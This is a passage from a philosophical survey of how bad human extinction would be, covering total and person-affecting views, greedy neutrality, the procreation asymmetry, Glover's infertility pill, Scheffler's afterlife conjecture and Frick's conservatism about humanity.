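Thorstad doubts the arguments that safety is near. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little explanation of how this would reduce the risk many times over. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at only one in 10,000. A colony on Mars would do much less against engineered diseases or hostile AI, which account for most of Ord's estimate of the total risk. Thorstad does not assess the suggestion that AI itself could end the dangerous period by bringing civilisation under the control of a single actor able to manage the risks. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that correcting three common errors further lowers the value of preventing catastrophe.

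His calculation shows that the size of the expected loss depends on a forecast of future risk. It does not refute Parfit's comparison, which concerns what humanity would lose if it had a long future. But even a small chance of a safe future can make the expected loss very large. Suppose there is a 1% chance that, after this century, the risk falls permanently to one in 100,000 per century. Removing a 20% risk now would then be worth about 200*v*, almost all of it from that 1% chance. Accepting this figure requires a willingness to let unlikely outcomes dominate the decision.

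### Acting on very long forecasts

Longtermism is the claim that what people should do depends mainly on how their actions might affect the very distant future. Critics object that nobody can predict such effects. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, tests this objection with two simple models that compare efforts to influence the far future with efforts to help people sooner. Both models assume that it gets harder to make a predictable difference the further ahead one looks. He finds that the case for longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value and don't mind relying on tiny chances of astronomical payoffs. On some plausible views of the world, however, the case depends heavily on those tiny chances, so a person who refuses to base decisions on them may reasonably reject it.

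Extinction is less exposed to this objection than most attempts to shape the future. A law passed today may be repealed or forgotten in a thousand years, but extinction is permanent. Nobody has to foresee what people will do in the year 12,000 to know that preventing extinction makes a lasting difference. It is still hard to predict whether another catastrophe would soon follow, which is Thorstad's point, and whether future lives would be good. If the future were equally likely to be good or bad by the same amount, its expected value would be zero no matter how many lives it contained.

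### What the living would have to give up

Supporters of the argument from future lives want governments to do more about nuclear war, pandemics and dangerous AI. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley object that the same premises would also justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. If a quadrillion good lives are at stake, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth a billion lives in expectation. Anyone who acted on that figure would choose the reduction over saving 900 million people from certain death.

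Shulman and Thornley describe policies that a government might adopt on this basis. It could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on any technology that carried even a slight existential risk. It could build underground colonies whose residents were permanently cut off from the world and trained to restart civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes on consumption and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. Very cautious regulation might also deprive living people of cures, so some would die sooner from ordinary causes. Most voters would reject such a programme, and Shulman and Thornley conclude that democratic governments cannot base their policy on the argument. They think that cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on prevention, even if it counts only people now alive.

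This is a serious objection to using the argument in politics, but it leaves open whether Parfit was right about how bad extinction would be. Mogensen separates the ranking of outcomes from what people are morally required to do. Someone could consistently believe that extinction is by far the worst thing that could happen and that nobody may force the living into misery to make it slightly less likely.

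Consequentialists, who hold that the right act is always the one with the best expected results, can't make that reply. Thorstad offers them a different one, that if the risk will remain high for many centuries, reducing it now is worth much less, and helping people who are poor or ill today may do more good. This makes their theory less demanding, but only by giving up the claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value. A consequentialist who expects humanity to become safe soon still has to accept the sacrifices.

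### Successors who are not human

On the total view, welfare counts equally whoever has it. If conscious AI systems replaced humanity and went on to live trillions of happy lives, total welfare might be as high as in a human future, or higher. The people killed would still lose up to 330 billion life-years, but the AI lives would make up for the much larger loss that Sagan calculated. On this view, the replacement of humanity would resemble ordinary mortality, which replaces one set of people with another every century. Even Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to intelligent life originating on Earth, which need not be human.

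The objection applies only to some causes of extinction. An asteroid or an engineered pandemic would leave no machine civilisation behind if it struck before anyone had built one, though Mogensen notes that a pandemic would probably spare most other animals, whose welfare also counts. If AI systems did survive, the force of the objection would depend on whether they were conscious and what their lives were like. Mogensen thinks that digital minds might make the future either extremely good or extremely bad, because they would be easy to copy and could have experiences unlike those of any animal. If the surviving systems felt nothing, the total view would count the loss of future human lives in full.

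A defender of human survival might instead appeal to the values that would govern the future. Present human values are surely mistaken in many ways, but Mogensen suggests that improving them may offer a better chance of a good future than leaving it to nature or to whatever values a successor species happened to have. On this view, even very strange descendants would be acceptable if they had come to differ from us for good reasons. For a total utilitarian, the argument rests on a prediction about who would produce more welfare. If evidence showed that the successors would be happier and more numerous than future humans, a total utilitarian would have to prefer that they replace us, as long as the gain exceeded the harm to the people alive at the time.

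## Views on which only people who exist can lose by extinction

People who accept Narveson's slogan favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. For them, the people who would never be born add nothing to the case against extinction, whereas total utilitarians count a possible life for as much as an actual one and so can end up welcoming humanity's replacement. If the slogan is right, extinction is only as bad as the harm to those it kills, which includes their lost years, their pain and fear, and the loss of any hopes that depended on someone coming after them. Torres would classify this as an equivalence view.

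*Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good* asks whether preventing extinction is more like saving 8 billion lives or 625 quadrillion, an estimate of how many people could ever be born. On Narveson's slogan, it is like saving 8 billion. The slogan also reverses Parfit's comparison of the two wars. Compared with peace, a war that kills 99% of people would take about 327 billion life-years from the living. Killing the remaining 1% would take another 3.3 billion, plus whatever people lose when nobody is left to continue what they began. The first loss is far greater than the second unless people have an enormous stake in having successors.

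Thornley writes in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that many such views rest on two claims. The first is that one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for somebody. The second is that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. If it were, never existing would be worse for that person, but there would be nobody for it to be worse for. Together, these claims imply that humanity continuing is no better than everyone ceasing to have children and humanity dying out, unless somebody who exists either way benefits from it continuing.

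By the same reasoning, if existing cannot be worse for someone than never existing, creating a child who will live in agony seems no worse than creating nobody. *It's Good To Create Happy People*, a December 2025 blog post surveying objections, gives the example of a machine that creates babies over a furnace. Most people who like the slogan therefore make an exception for miserable lives, and that exception matters for extinction.

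In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) reaches a similar position through contractualism, roughly the theory that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle permitting it. She considers four possible objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She accepts only the last two. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply that she and the philosopher Johann Frick both rely on an assumption about merely possible people when they exclude the unborn.

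### An asteroid due in 150 years

Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid that will kill everyone in 150 years, and a 1% rise in taxes today would pay to deflect it. Unless medicine slows ageing dramatically, everyone now alive will have died of other causes before it arrives. For a presentist, who counts only people alive now, the only reason to pay is the comfort the living would take in knowing their descendants were safe. This is the only setting where "we all die anyway" works as an argument about the size of the loss, because the asteroid would kill no one the presentist counts.

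For a necessitarian, the reason to pay for deflecting the asteroid depends on whether its victims will be born whatever the government chooses. If they will, each stands to lose decades of life, and with today's population and ages the total would again be about 330 billion life-years. But a national tax changes when people move, marry and conceive, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. After 150 years, everyone alive might be a different person from those who would have been alive without the tax. The victims would then exist only because the government decided not to deflect the asteroid, so that decision would not be worse for them, and the necessitarian would have no more reason to pay than the presentist.

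This is a version of Parfit's non-identity problem. In Thornley's example, someone can create either Healthy, with a welfare of 100, or Unhealthy, a different person with a welfare of 1. On narrow person-affecting views, either choice is permissible because neither person exists in both outcomes. On wide views, Healthy and Unhealthy count as counterparts across outcomes even though they are different people, so the chooser must create Healthy. A wide necessitarian can pair the asteroid's victims with the people who would be alive if it missed, and count the lost decades. Later generations have no counterparts left, so the loss stays at about 330 billion life-years.

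That is probably the verdict most people who like the slogan want, but Thornley argues in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* that both kinds of view fail, the wide kind when the choices come one after another. Suppose a couple can have Amy now, with a life barely worth living, and years later can have Bobby, with a far better one. If they had to pick one child in a single decision, a wide view would require them to pick Bobby. Once Amy exists, a defender of the wide view must either let the couple stop there, though choosing that outcome in a single decision would have been wrong, or hold that having had Amy obliges them to have Bobby. Thornley thinks a plausible practical implication is that individuals and governments should do more to reduce the risk of extinction this century.

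It also matters whether deflection would make existing people worse off. On hard views, it is wrong to make existing people worse off in order to create new people, however happy the new people would be. On soft views, doing so can be permissible but is never obligatory. Thornley describes a case in which there will be no future generations unless one person endures the small pain of scratching a finger. If only welfare matters, the scratch is wrong on a hard view and optional on a soft view. Few people would accept either conclusion, though many would explain their reaction by the value of humanity itself rather than the happiness of possible people.

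### Broome's argument against neutrality

The philosopher John Broome argues that neutrality about new lives is unstable, regardless of what it implies about asteroids. Mogensen presents the argument by adding more worlds to the example of Afryea and Beom-seok. The numbers represent lifetime welfare, and any number above zero represents a life worth living.

| World | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
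| A | 5 | never exists |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 1 |
| E | 4 | 4 |
| F | 6 | 1 |

The first three worlds rule out exact neutrality, because it would make B and C equally good. The defender of neutrality can instead say that A is incomparable with B, C and D, meaning that it is neither better nor worse than any of them, nor exactly as good. People sometimes say the same of two very different careers. Incomparable things need not be equally good, so C can be better than B while A is incomparable with both.

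From A to E, Afryea loses a unit of welfare, which is bad, and Beom-seok comes into existence, which is supposed to be neutral, so E ought to be worse than A. But E is better than D, because the same two people exist in both, and in E they have more total welfare and share it equally. If E were worse than A, D would be worse than A too. Neutrality rules that out, since D only adds a good life to A. So E is not worse than A, and the supposedly neutral addition has cancelled Afryea's loss. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy, "able to swallow up bad things and neutralize them".

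Greedy neutrality can also cancel goods. In F, Afryea gains a unit of welfare and Beom-seok has a life at welfare level 1, so F should be better than A. But B is better than F, again because it has more welfare, equally distributed. If F were better than A, B would also be better than A, which is incompatible with neutrality. So F is not better than A.

Broome concludes that we should give up neutrality. He thinks a bad change combined with a neutral one should be bad overall. He also points out that neutrality was attractive because people wanted to set population effects aside when making decisions, which they can't do under greedy neutrality because those effects can cancel everything else. Frick and several others keep neutrality and reject the principle that a bad change combined with a neutral one is bad overall.

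*It's Good To Create Happy People* raises a further objection to incomparability. If a job as a lawyer and a job as a doctor are incomparable, a slightly higher salary would not make the lawyer's job better than the doctor's, but a vast improvement in every aspect of it would. On the incomparability view, however, no increase in welfare makes creating a new person better than creating nobody, so creating Tim is incomparable with creating nobody whether his welfare would be 10 or a trillion. A defender could answer that both jobs would serve the interests of one person, who can weigh them, while nobody gains or loses if Tim is never created. That answer explains why raising Tim's welfare makes no difference, but it sounds more like a reason to call his creation exactly neutral, which was the reading that failed.

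### What greedy neutrality implies about extinction

Let Afryea stand for everyone now alive. In world A, a catastrophe ends their lives early, at a welfare of 5, and no one is born after them. In world F, they live out their lives, reach a welfare of 6, and have descendants with modest but worthwhile lives. Since F is not better than A, humanity's survival would not be better than its extinction, even though the catastrophe harms every living person. The slogan was supposed to make extinction as bad as the harm to the living, but under greedy neutrality even that harm may not make extinction worse than survival.

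A necessitarian avoids this by never counting Beom-seok when his existence depends on the choice. Afryea gets 6 in F and 5 in A, so survival is better. But the necessitarian's ranking changes with the available options. If A, B and F are all available, only Afryea is sure to exist, and F is best. If A becomes impossible, Beom-seok will exist whatever happens, and B is now better than F, even though nobody was going to choose A. Someone who wants to know how bad extinction would be, rather than what to do about it, may find this hard to accept.

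People who accept the slogan also face the opposite worry, that their view makes extinction desirable. This worry arises because they make an exception for miserable lives. The resulting view, which philosophers call the procreation asymmetry, holds that there is a strong moral reason not to create someone whose life would not be worth living, but no moral reason to create someone just because their life would be good. Roberts credits McMahan with first articulating the asymmetry. In *Problems of Population Theory* (1981), McMahan was already asking what moral reasons there are to ensure that the human race survives indefinitely.

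The philosopher Nils Holtug imagines a generation deciding whether to have children or let humanity end. Among billions of descendants, a few would surely be miserable. Under the asymmetry, their misery is a reason not to have children, but the happiness of all the others is no reason to have them. The asymmetry therefore seems to favour extinction, however good the future would be on average.

Mogensen replies that Holtug's conclusion depends on the same principle, that something bad combined with something neutral is bad overall, and that anyone who accepts neutrality already has reason to reject that principle. A case with a third person, Csaba, shows this.

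| World | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| H | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| I | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Outcome I is plausibly better than outcome H, because Csaba gains 4 and Beom-seok loses only 2. H is not worse than G, because it only adds good lives to G. So outcome I is not worse than G either, although it contains a life that is not worth living. Similarly, a future in which most people flourish and some suffer need not be worse than no future.

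The defence works only if most future lives are good enough, and it does not show that survival is better than extinction. A person who accepts the asymmetry might also value art, knowledge or the human species for their own sake, and hope that these values make survival better. Mogensen warns that greedy neutrality could prevent this too, so someone who uses it to resist the case for extinction may also have to give up the case against extinction.

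### The infertility pill

A catastrophe mixes the loss of future people with the deaths of living ones. Jonathan Glover's infertility pill separates them. It gives everyone who takes it a better life but makes them sterile, so humanity ends with the present generation if everybody takes it. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, assigns these welfare levels:

| Choice | People now alive | Future people |
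|---|---|---|
| Many people refuse the pill | 8 | 10 |
| Everyone takes the pill | 10 | never exist |

The pill benefits every living person, so anyone who counts only the living should recommend it. McMahan, who considers extinction "the worst of all practically possible events", thinks that taking it would make things worse. He therefore concludes that the explanation of why it would be worse must refer to the people who could have had good lives.

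Roberts extracts three premises from his unpublished paper on extinction:

1. Merely possible people matter for their own sake, and not only because their happiness would add to a total.
2. They have moral status even though they never actually exist.
3. Coming into existence with a good life is a benefit to the person.

In *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, a comment on an anti-natalist article, McMahan (2024) says that a good life is good for the person who has it, but not better for them than never existing. He calls this a noncomparative benefit.

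Roberts accepts all three premises but argues that McMahan also needs a fourth, that a loss counts against an outcome even if the person who suffers it never exists in that outcome. She rejects this fourth premise. She thinks possible people matter, but on her loss distinction thesis, a person's loss makes an outcome worse only if that person does or will exist in it. When a car hits a child, the child's loss counts against the outcome in which it happens. When a couple decide not to have a child, the child's loss has no moral weight because the child never exists in that outcome.

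McMahan argues from parity that if the misery a child would suffer is a reason, for that child's sake, not to create them, then the happiness another child would enjoy should be a reason to create that one. Roberts replies that the two losses differ, because the miserable child exists in the world that is bad for them, while the happy child does not exist in the world where they miss out. Her reply shows that the parity argument depends on the loss distinction thesis being false, though it does not prove the thesis.

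His other argument concerns a distant planet that people could settle. Many of the settlers would have lives with a well-being of 10, and a much smaller number would have lives at −10. If happiness gives no reason to create anyone, nothing offsets the misery of the few, and settling the planet seems wrong. Roberts agrees that this verdict would be mistaken. She argues that settlement is permissible because each possible settler has a high chance of a good life, just as a parent may choose a risky treatment that will probably help a child greatly but might leave the child miserable.

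Yet she ranks the settled planet, with its miserable minority, below the empty one. This is a large concession, because if the same ranking applies on Earth, having another generation could be permissible and yet produce a worse outcome than ending the species, as long as a few of its members were miserable. Mogensen's defence of the asymmetry avoids this result, but only by accepting that some outcomes are incomparable. Roberts instead treats a world with an added happy person as exactly as good as the world without them, provided nobody could have made that person happier. This lets her avoid Broome's contradiction. When C is available, she counts B as worse than A, because Beom-seok could have had 6 and gets only 5.

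In a review of Roberts's *The Existence Puzzles*, Bykvist (2024) tests her principles on a case about extinction. If humanity continued, every future human would live in bliss, but one living person, Grumpy, would be very slightly worse off. Nobody else alive would notice a difference. Roberts's principles then require people to let humanity die out painlessly. Bykvist finds this result unwelcome, though he adds that every theory in population ethics has some unwelcome results.

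McMahan's position also faces a dilemma, which he admits in a passage that Roberts quotes. He ranks four reasons from strongest to weakest: not to harm an existing person, not to create a miserable one, to benefit an existing one, and to create a happy one. If this last reason is weak, extinction is less bad than many believe, and if it is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most would accept.

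The weak version might still be enough if reasons to create good lives add up across people. If creating a good life mattered only a millionth as much as giving an equal benefit to someone alive, creating a quadrillion good lives would matter as much as giving that benefit to a billion living people. But Roberts doubts that these reasons add up at all. She argues that creating twenty happy children does not make up for mistreating one who already exists.

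Intuitions about the pill may also reflect something other than the value of new lives. Roberts finds it hard to imagine that people would be better off with no chance of having a baby or enjoying anyone else's. The Center for Reducing Suffering similarly notes that extinction in general can frustrate what existing people want. It proposes imagining that people contentedly choose not to have children, and argues that without such distractions, it is questionable whether creating happy people for their own sake is important. *Would Human Extinction Be Morally Wrong?* (2014) reaches the compatible conclusion that philosophers have not given a promising explanation of why extinction through an end to reproduction would be wrong, and that some forms of it may be permissible.

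### One child or a slightly safer world

Thornley's example of a donor with $4,500 is closer to the decisions many people face than the infertility pill is. A gift to the Against Malaria Foundation would save a child who would live 70 more good years. A gift to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear dangers, would raise the chance that humanity survives the century by one in ten quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. If humanity survives, the donor expects it to produce 10¹⁷ good lives of about 70 years each. The nuclear gift therefore adds ten lives in expectation, or 700 years, which is ten times as much as the malaria gift.

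If a donor instead counts only people now alive, lowering the risk of immediate extinction by 10⁻¹⁶ is worth 330 billion life-years times 10⁻¹⁶, or about 17 minutes of life in total across the whole world. The child's 70 years are worth about two million times more.

Such a donor should still consider extinction, because this result depends on how little the gift changes the risk. If a project could lower the risk of immediate extinction by one in a million, it would save an expected 330,000 life-years, as much as saving about 4,700 children. At $4,500 a child, that would justify spending around $21 million. The person-affecting donor's limit would be much lower than that of a total utilitarian who accepts the figure of 10¹⁷ lives.

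### Splitting people instead of creating them

One of the main attractions of person-affecting views is that they avoid extreme sacrifices for possible people. Thornley argues that this advantage disappears if people can divide instead of having children. In his example, adapted from Parfit, surgeons split Anna's brain and put each half into an exact replica of her body. Both resulting people, Lefty and Righty, have her psychology, and her stream of consciousness continues unbroken into each.

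| | No split | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, before any split | 80 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Lefty | never exists | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Righty | never exists | 100 | 10 | 60 |

If a person-affecting view treats Lefty and Righty as extra people, like children who might never be born, then only Anna counts. A hard view would then forbid Split 1 because her figure falls from 80 to 70, even though Split 1 seems far better for her. If only Lefty had survived the operation, Anna would in effect have gone on to a wonderful life, and it is hard to see how Righty's survival could spoil that.

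Treating only Lefty or only Righty as Anna's continuation, and the other as extra, would be arbitrary, since the two halves of the brain could be exactly alike. Counting each at half weight gives the right answer for Split 1, which scores 170, but the wrong one for Split 3, which scores 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, less than the 80 Anna gets without a split. Split 2 seems better for Anna than no split, because Lefty's 90 more than makes up for what she loses and Righty takes nothing away. Split 3 has more welfare than Split 2 and shares it more equally, so it should be even better for her.

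The remaining option is to count Lefty and Righty in full. Thornley thinks this is the only answer true to the spirit of a person-affecting view, but it brings back the problems of the total view. If Anna could divide at once into 81 people, each with a welfare of 1, their total of 81 would exceed her 80, so on this view she ought to divide. It could also be right to split a happy person rather than relieve someone else's suffering.

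A person-affecting view that adds up welfare and uses expected value can also demand extreme sacrifices for the far future. If humans reproduced by dividing every 70 years, each future person would continue somebody now alive. The view would then require the present generation to make its own lives barely worth living for a minute increase in the chance of a future with 10¹⁷ wonderful lives. Thornley puts the threshold for that increase at eight in ten million, but dividing eight billion lives by 10¹⁷ gives eight in a hundred million.

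A defender might blame the assumption that welfare should be added up, or the rule that people must always do what is best. Thornley replies that a supporter of an impersonal view can drop those assumptions too. A better response is that the people who make the sacrifice benefit from dividing. They give up their happiness for a future that is, in every way that matters, their own, whereas in the ordinary case living people give up theirs so that strangers can exist. Thornley admits he has no further argument against this reply to the sacrifice case, but the huge sacrifice and tiny chance of success trouble him just as much when he would be the one to benefit.

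The reply is strong there, because many people object to the total view on the ground that it takes from some people to create others. It is weaker when splitting one person means leaving someone else to suffer, since the sufferer gains nothing. Neither case shows that an unborn person loses anything by never existing, so someone who accepts the slogan because the unborn lose nothing can keep it. People who accepted it mainly to avoid ruinous sacrifices may not need it, since Mogensen's distinction between ranking outcomes and assigning duties already offers a way to avoid them.

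## Arguments from what humanity's survival means to the living

Someone who thinks the unborn lose nothing by never existing may still fear extinction more than their own death. Reactions to the infertility pill hint at this, since people may object to it without caring about the happiness of possible people. They might object because the living gain something from having successors, or because humanity itself has value, and neither reason requires adding up future welfare.

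### The second death

The journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) compared two catastrophes in *The Fate of the Earth*, a book about nuclear war. In the first, a war kills billions of people, but a few million survive on a habitable planet and may one day repopulate it. In the second, a substance sterilises everyone but does no other harm, so the species dies out without anyone dying early. Schell called the death of mankind, which cancels all future generations, a "second death". A war that made the Earth uninhabitable would also kill everyone alive, and he worried that those billions of deaths would keep people from noticing the loss of future generations.

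Schell argues that it is a mistake to think of extinction as a personal danger. A reader who does so may conclude that it adds nothing to her own death, which will already take everything from her, and may even find some comfort in dying along with everyone else. But "Death cuts off life; extinction cuts off birth", Schell writes, and everyone alive has already been born. Extinction threatens what Hannah Arendt called the common world, meaning the institutions, cities, sciences and works of art that people enter at birth and leave behind at death. This world survives each individual's death but not the end of the species. Schell grants that death is more terrible than extinction in one respect, because people can avoid extinction but not death.

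A person-affecting theorist can accept that the common world matters to people now alive, who spend much of their lives working in it. Such a theorist will find it harder to explain what is wrong with cancelling future generations, and Schell himself asks whom that crime would be against.

His account does not help us weigh extinction against deaths, because he treats the loss from extinction as infinite. He argues that even a small chance of an infinite loss is infinitely bad, so people have no right to gamble and should act as though a nuclear war were certain to end the species. On this view, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is as bad as an even chance, and a treaty that reduced the risk from the second to the first would achieve nothing. Any number of ordinary deaths would also be acceptable in exchange for removing the last trace of risk.

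### A world that ends after you

In his lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), published the following year in the book *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler tries to show how much the living depend on having successors. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He predicts that most people would feel deep dismay, even though they wouldn't be there to see it, and that many of their projects would seem less worth pursuing. A cancer researcher would have little reason to carry on, since a cure may be decades away and even an immediate one would help people only briefly. People who work on earthquake safety, reform institutions or maintain a tradition would be in a similar position. Many couples would probably decide against having children.

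The researcher's own mortality has no such effect. People cheerfully work on cures that they don't expect to live to see.

Some of the dismay must come from the thought of the asteroid killing one's family and friends. To set that aside, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born anywhere for more than 25 years, but everyone alive can still live out a normal life. James imagines people becoming apathetic and depressed, and losing interest even in pleasures such as sex, music and food. Scheffler does not insist on the details, but he thinks people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them. He calls this the afterlife conjecture, using "afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after one's own death.

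Everyone now alive will die before very long, in both the infertile world and the real one. Leaders in the real world don't treat this as a crisis. The infertile world differs only in that no new people are born, yet its inhabitants would regard their situation as a catastrophe. Scheffler concludes that, in certain respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival or that of the people we love. He means that people's ability to find things worth doing depends more on humanity's survival than on their own. He does not claim that people, many of whom are terrified of dying, would generally put posterity first.

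If he is right, people can accept that everyone alive will die partly because they assume that others will live after them, so "we all die anyway" is a poor reason to be calm about extinction.

### Doubts about the psychology and the inference

Scheffler admits that these arguments rest on guesses about how people would feel. The infertile world might be so distressing only because its inhabitants had expected humanity to continue, whereas everyone grows up knowing that they will die. Scheffler doubts that people raised knowing they were the last generation would be any more confident in the value of what they did. People might instead dread growing old with nobody to feed or nurse them. Scheffler imagines robots providing that care, and finds it incredible that people would then face the end of humanity as calmly as they face their own deaths. His replies are plausible, but they are also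 guesses.

Other philosophers expect a milder reaction. Trisel's point that most goals don't need later generations applies here too, and Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, argues that both imagined worlds might preserve a good deal of value and meaning. Scheffler himself accepts that relief from severe pain would still matter, and he thinks friendship would too. The asteroid case may also exaggerate the effect, because it combines the end of humanity with a particularly bad ending. People might feel differently if humanity finished what it could and wound up its affairs over several centuries.

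Even if the psychology is right, people's reactions might be mistaken. *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* (2018) distinguishes how people would respond to the news from how they ought to respond. Scheffler's conjecture directly supports only the claim that many things would stop mattering to people if they lost confidence in humanity's future. It is a further claim that those things would actually lose their value, though Scheffler thinks people implicitly believe this too. If a drug could make them falsely believe humanity would continue, they would not expect taking it to make their work worthwhile again.

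That belief is surely correct about cancer research, but Scheffler is unsure whether it holds for history or philosophy. If enough worthwhile activities remained to fill a life, members of the last generation could live as well as anyone before them and still have reason to lament that nobody would follow.

Another problem is that what people's motivation depends on most is not necessarily what matters most to them. The founder of a family firm might lose heart on learning that it will close soon after her death, although her own mortality never discouraged her. That does not mean she would give her life to save the firm. An essay on Scheffler's book in Boston Review describes the demoralisation as a response to a separate catastrophe, understandable however one feels about one's own death. People may also have become calm about mortality by caring about things that will outlast them. Losing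 those things would then upset them more than a death for which they had already prepared.

Many commentators had replied to Scheffler that helping oneself or one's living loved ones is enough to give a life meaning. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, accepts that people can reasonably care more about humanity's fate than about their own, but bases this concern on their attachment to humanity rather than on what they contribute to its future. A retired man with no projects left could then have as much reason to dread extinction as the cancer researcher.

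### What the living would give up for successors

Choosing between one's own life and humanity's survival is a more direct test than loss of motivation. Scheffler imagines choosing between dying sooner while humanity survives and living longer as the only human being on Earth. He would choose without hesitation to die sooner. But he would also rather die along with everyone else than live on alone, so the choice mostly shows how much he needs company. The philosopher Niko Kolodny suggested a better test, in which you can either die sooner and humanity will survive, or live to old age and humanity will perish when you do. Loneliness could not explain a preference for dying sooner here.

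Answers to Kolodny's question could be used to weigh humanity's survival against deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that the average person would give up five of their forty remaining years. For 8.3 billion people, that is about 42 billion life-years, or an eighth of what the living would lose if everyone died now. Universal infertility would not shorten anyone's life, but by this measure it would be as bad for the living as losing 42 billion life-years. A model that counts only years of life would leave out this preference.

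On Scheffler's account, the importance of humanity's survival would not keep growing with the length of the future. He recalls a scene in the film *Annie Hall* in which nine-year-old Alvy Singer won't do his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. The scene is funny because almost nobody is troubled by an end billions of years away. Scheffler thinks people need humanity to last for a long and indefinite time after them, but not forever, so his argument does not support Sagan's factor of a million.

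A person-affecting theorist can recognize this kind of loss because it falls on people who exist. But if extinction is sudden, people who never learn that it is coming never become discouraged. If only their attitudes count, they lose nothing beyond their remaining years. They lose more only if they, like McMahan's man on the island, can be made worse off by a failure they never hear about.

Finneron-Burns's contractualist account excludes the unborn but counts the same dismay as a form of psychological trauma. On this account, anyone who released Schell's sterilising substance would wrong every living person who dreaded an infertile world or wanted children. If everyone freely chose to be childless and was content with the result, nobody would have grounds to object, and humanity could die out without anyone acting wrongly.

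Person-affecting theorists should mostly accept this argument. But it concerns how people may treat one another, so it does not settle how bad it would be if a natural disease made everyone infertile.

It also provides no simple exchange rate between separate deaths and the risk of extinction. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, people compare objections one person at a time, so eight billion objections do not combine into one that is eight billion times stronger. A woman killed in an extinction has much the same objection as a woman of her age killed alone, plus whatever the loss of successors means to her. Contractualists can let numbers decide between otherwise equal claims, but that doesn't establish how many separate deaths would be as bad as a given risk of extinction.

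### Humanity as something worth keeping

The reasons considered so far weaken if the living stop caring about successors. Frick argued in 2017 that humanity has value for its own sake. He pointed to its capacities for complex language, rational thought, art and science, and to its responsiveness to moral reasons and sense of history. Anyone who recognises this value should care whether humanity lasts.

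The argument is conservative in a sense that the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended in 2012. Cohen's conservative is biased towards keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. For example, a person who loves a painting values the painting itself and not only its beauty, so they would not swap it for a slightly more beautiful one.

This explains why many people want humanity to continue without wanting as many people as possible to be alive at once. On the total view, it is equally good for trillions of happy people to live all at once before humanity dies out or to live spread over a million years. Frick can prefer the longer history, and in Handfield's example he can prefer a population the size of Swindon's that lasts a long time to one the size of New York's that soon dies out. Cohen's bias also gives people a reason not to let happier machines replace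 them.

Finneron-Burns thinks Frick moves too easily between humanity and individual humans. Frick says that cherishing something does not commit anyone to wanting more instances of it. People can protect the Great Sphinx of Giza, for example, without building another. But humans die, so if the valuable things are individual humans, people could cherish every one of them and still let the species end. Frick has told Finneron-Burns that he does not intend this. Her comparison of humanity to a forest suggests an answer on his behalf, since preserving a forest means replacing its trees but not planting as many as possible. It remains unclear how many people would be enough to preserve humanity.

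It is also unclear what has to survive. Frick imagines generations that follow one another with no knowledge that earlier ones existed, and thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. He also wants humanity to flourish, not merely survive. But Finneron-Burns points out that if humanity consists of its abilities and achievements, it could continue without any humans. Mogensen expects a conservative to care instead about whether our descendants resemble people as they are now, which would exclude descendants who became radically alien.

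Mogensen doubts that conservatism supports survival as strongly as Frick hopes. Cohen wanted to conserve things that are valuable on the whole, not unjust institutions with some good features. If the future held so much suffering that a total utilitarian would prefer extinction, humanity would probably not qualify. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that humanity had already lost its worthy status through the Holocaust, so its end would no longer be a special tragedy. That verdict seems unfair to the victims, who belonged to the species as much as the killers did.

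Mogensen's ecological objection is harder to dismiss. If species and ecosystems have value in themselves, a conservative should want to protect them from people. Over the past 500 years, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have gone extinct at rates at least as high as those that produced the five great mass extinctions. New species may eventually replace them, as tropical rainforests arose after the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs, but for a conservative, replacements do little to make up for the loss. These extinctions give people a strong reason to change how they live, but they count in favour of human extinction only if people will not change and the species they destroy are together worth more than humanity.

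Frick hoped to combine his view with neutrality about new lives. Strict person-affecting theorists can't accept his view, because it counts the childless ending as worse even if that ending is worse for nobody. People who are only neutral about adding happy lives can accept it, but they run into the greedy neutrality that Mogensen described. Two possible futures might contain the same people. In the first, they have modest lives and humanity keeps everything Frick values. In the second, humanity has lost some of that, but everyone is vastly happier. If the second future is better than the first, and neutrality implies that the second is no better than an empty world, then the first is no better than an empty world either. Frick could answer that no gain in happiness makes up for what humanity has lost, which is an extreme position. He could also say that people have a reason to keep humanity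 going even if its survival would not be better overall.

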